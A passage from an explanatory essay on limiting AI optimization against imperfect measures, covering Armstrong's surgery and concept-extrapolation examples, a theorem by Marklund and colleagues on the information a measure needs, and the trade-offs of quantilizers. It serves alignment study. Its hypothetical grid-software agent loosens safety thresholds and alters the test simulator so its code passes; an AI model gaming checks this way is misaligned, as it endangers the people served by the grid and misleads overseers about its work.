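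The system would then maximize the score while keeping these features as common as they are after successful operations. This rules out the acid, because patients dissolved by it would not survive or pay tax, but it allows the laser.

Armstrong admits that a strict version would have absurd results. The system would have to cause some pain, avoid reducing the risk of dementia, and prompt patients to thank it and file their tax returns. People would therefore need to tell the system which features they value and which it may ignore. It could then increase the valued features until the usual associations stopped holding. For instance, freedom from pain normally goes with a good life, but not when a patient spends every waking moment drugged. Armstrong would also start with small changes and ask for feedback on each.

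Armstrong thinks this limit would be easier to calibrate than a quantilizer's f, because people can comment on features. The limit also uses information about outcomes that M leaves out. But it protects only what the listed features reflect. A treatment that left patients alive, grateful and solvent but unable to recognize their families would pass if nobody had recorded that effect.

Armstrong's later work deals with what to do once the usual associations break down. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he describes a system that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The expression and the word always match, so the pictures don't show which one the reward is about. If the system later becomes able to change the text, it can write "happy" on a picture of someone who is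 not smiling.

Armstrong wants the system to detect when the two features no longer occur together and generate several candidates for what its reward means. One candidate would be based on the word and another on the expression, and people could say which they had meant. Unlabelled data can show which candidates matter. If every training image shows a zero above a zero or a one above a one, any part of either digit could be the basis for the label. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one give the system reason to treat the top and bottom digits as separate features.

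Unlabelled examples from beyond the break can show that the old features no longer go together, even to someone who doesn't know what any example is worth. This weakens the argument that only measurements of G beyond the break can reveal it. But someone still has to obtain the examples, and there may be more than one reasonable way to extend from the old cases to the new ones. Armstrong told AXRP that no theory shows that such extensions must succeed or that they must fail, and he regards the question as mostly one for experiments.

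### Capability and the information in a measure

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue for limiting optimization by modelling a system that optimizes without limits. A designer fixes a measure M in advance, and M depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them. The system then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected M.

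They compare the result with the status quo, defined as the best expected G from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the goal. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They also compare the result with a fully informed system that maximizes a measure unrelated to the goal. Such a system might rearrange the whole world to suit an arbitrary score, and in the cases they consider this is far worse than the status quo. They call a result catastrophic if its expected G is below a threshold t between the two.

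Their main theorem gives the least information about G that M must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(t, b)

The number b is slightly above the expected G from maximizing an unrelated measure. D(t, b) is the KL divergence, in bits, between coins that land heads with probabilities t and b. The number p is the highest average chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome if it tried.

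This is because M has to work as a ranked list of safe outcomes. Most of them will be impossible in the actual environment, so the list needs about 1/p entries before the system reaches one it can achieve. Suppose t is 0.5, b is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and M must contain at least 4 billion bits about the goal. A human judgement between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion judgements to keep a fully capable system from doing worse than the status quo.

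Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. The agent is scored on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. The designer could forbid both actions after discovering them, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many such failures to list in advance.

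The theorem depends on strong assumptions. One is that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a value, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could still be tiny, because similar outcomes are likely to be possible or impossible together. But if the safe outcomes form a few broad groups that a capable system can nearly always reach, p is close to 1 and the same calculation gives a requirement of only about 4 bits. The theorem also assumes that what people value is unrelated to what is achievable, which seems doubtful because people developed their values by living in the world.

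For their coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe list might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe them. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, pointing to a safe one takes about 10 bits.

Their other main theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimization. The system still maximizes M, but a KL penalty keeps it near the harmless starting policies. Optimization pressure, λ, is the weight on M relative to this penalty. They prove that however few bits a designer can supply, some measure within that limit and some positive λ give a better result than the status quo, provided only that some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others.

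The limited system multiplies each starting policy's probability by e^(λM), using that policy's expected M. When λ is close to zero, the average G changes by about λ times the covariance of M and G among the starting policies. If that covariance is positive, a small enough positive λ raises the average G, however G behaves at extreme values of M. In the example with a break at 4, expected G rises from 0 to about 1.9 at λ = 2.3, returns to 0 near λ = 3.7, and is −3.4 at λ = 5.

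The theorem proves that a helpful setting exists, but not how to find it or how large the gain would be. If M contains very little information, the gain might be tiny. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that, instead of a permanent limit, M could be updated while the system works. People could give feedback on what they see the system doing, and it could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They don't prove that this would prevent catastrophe.

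### The cost of excluding unfamiliar options

A limit based on familiarity restricts unfamiliar good options as much as unfamiliar bad ones. Suppose human researchers would think of a particular cure once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% of their ideas would choose that cure at most once in ten million attempts. The same bound applies to an equally rare disaster. MIRI accepts that avoiding unconventional strategies reduces both the benefits and the risks of very capable systems.

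Whether this is a good trade depends mainly on how bad the failures could be. Suppose an untested option has a 90% chance of being worth 10 more than the best familiar one and a 10% chance of being worth 1,000 less. It loses 91 on average, so the limit is worthwhile. If the possible loss were only 50, the untested option would gain 4 on average, and a strict limit would do harm. The case for limits is therefore strongest where a failure would be irreversible, and in those cases nobody can find the break by testing to failure.

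Armstrong's surgery example shows why a better choice of limit cannot entirely remove this drawback. The records contain neither lasers nor acid, and the acid scores higher on M, so familiarity and M together give no reason to prefer the laser. Preferring it requires other information about G, such as what happened to the patients afterwards.

The limit can move with new measurements of G. If surgeons try the laser on a few patients and the results are good, laser surgery can become part of the trusted distribution, and the next search can start from there. But the developers need a new estimate of the average error in each round. Keeping the top 10% twice, with no new measurements in between, is the same as keeping the top 1% once.
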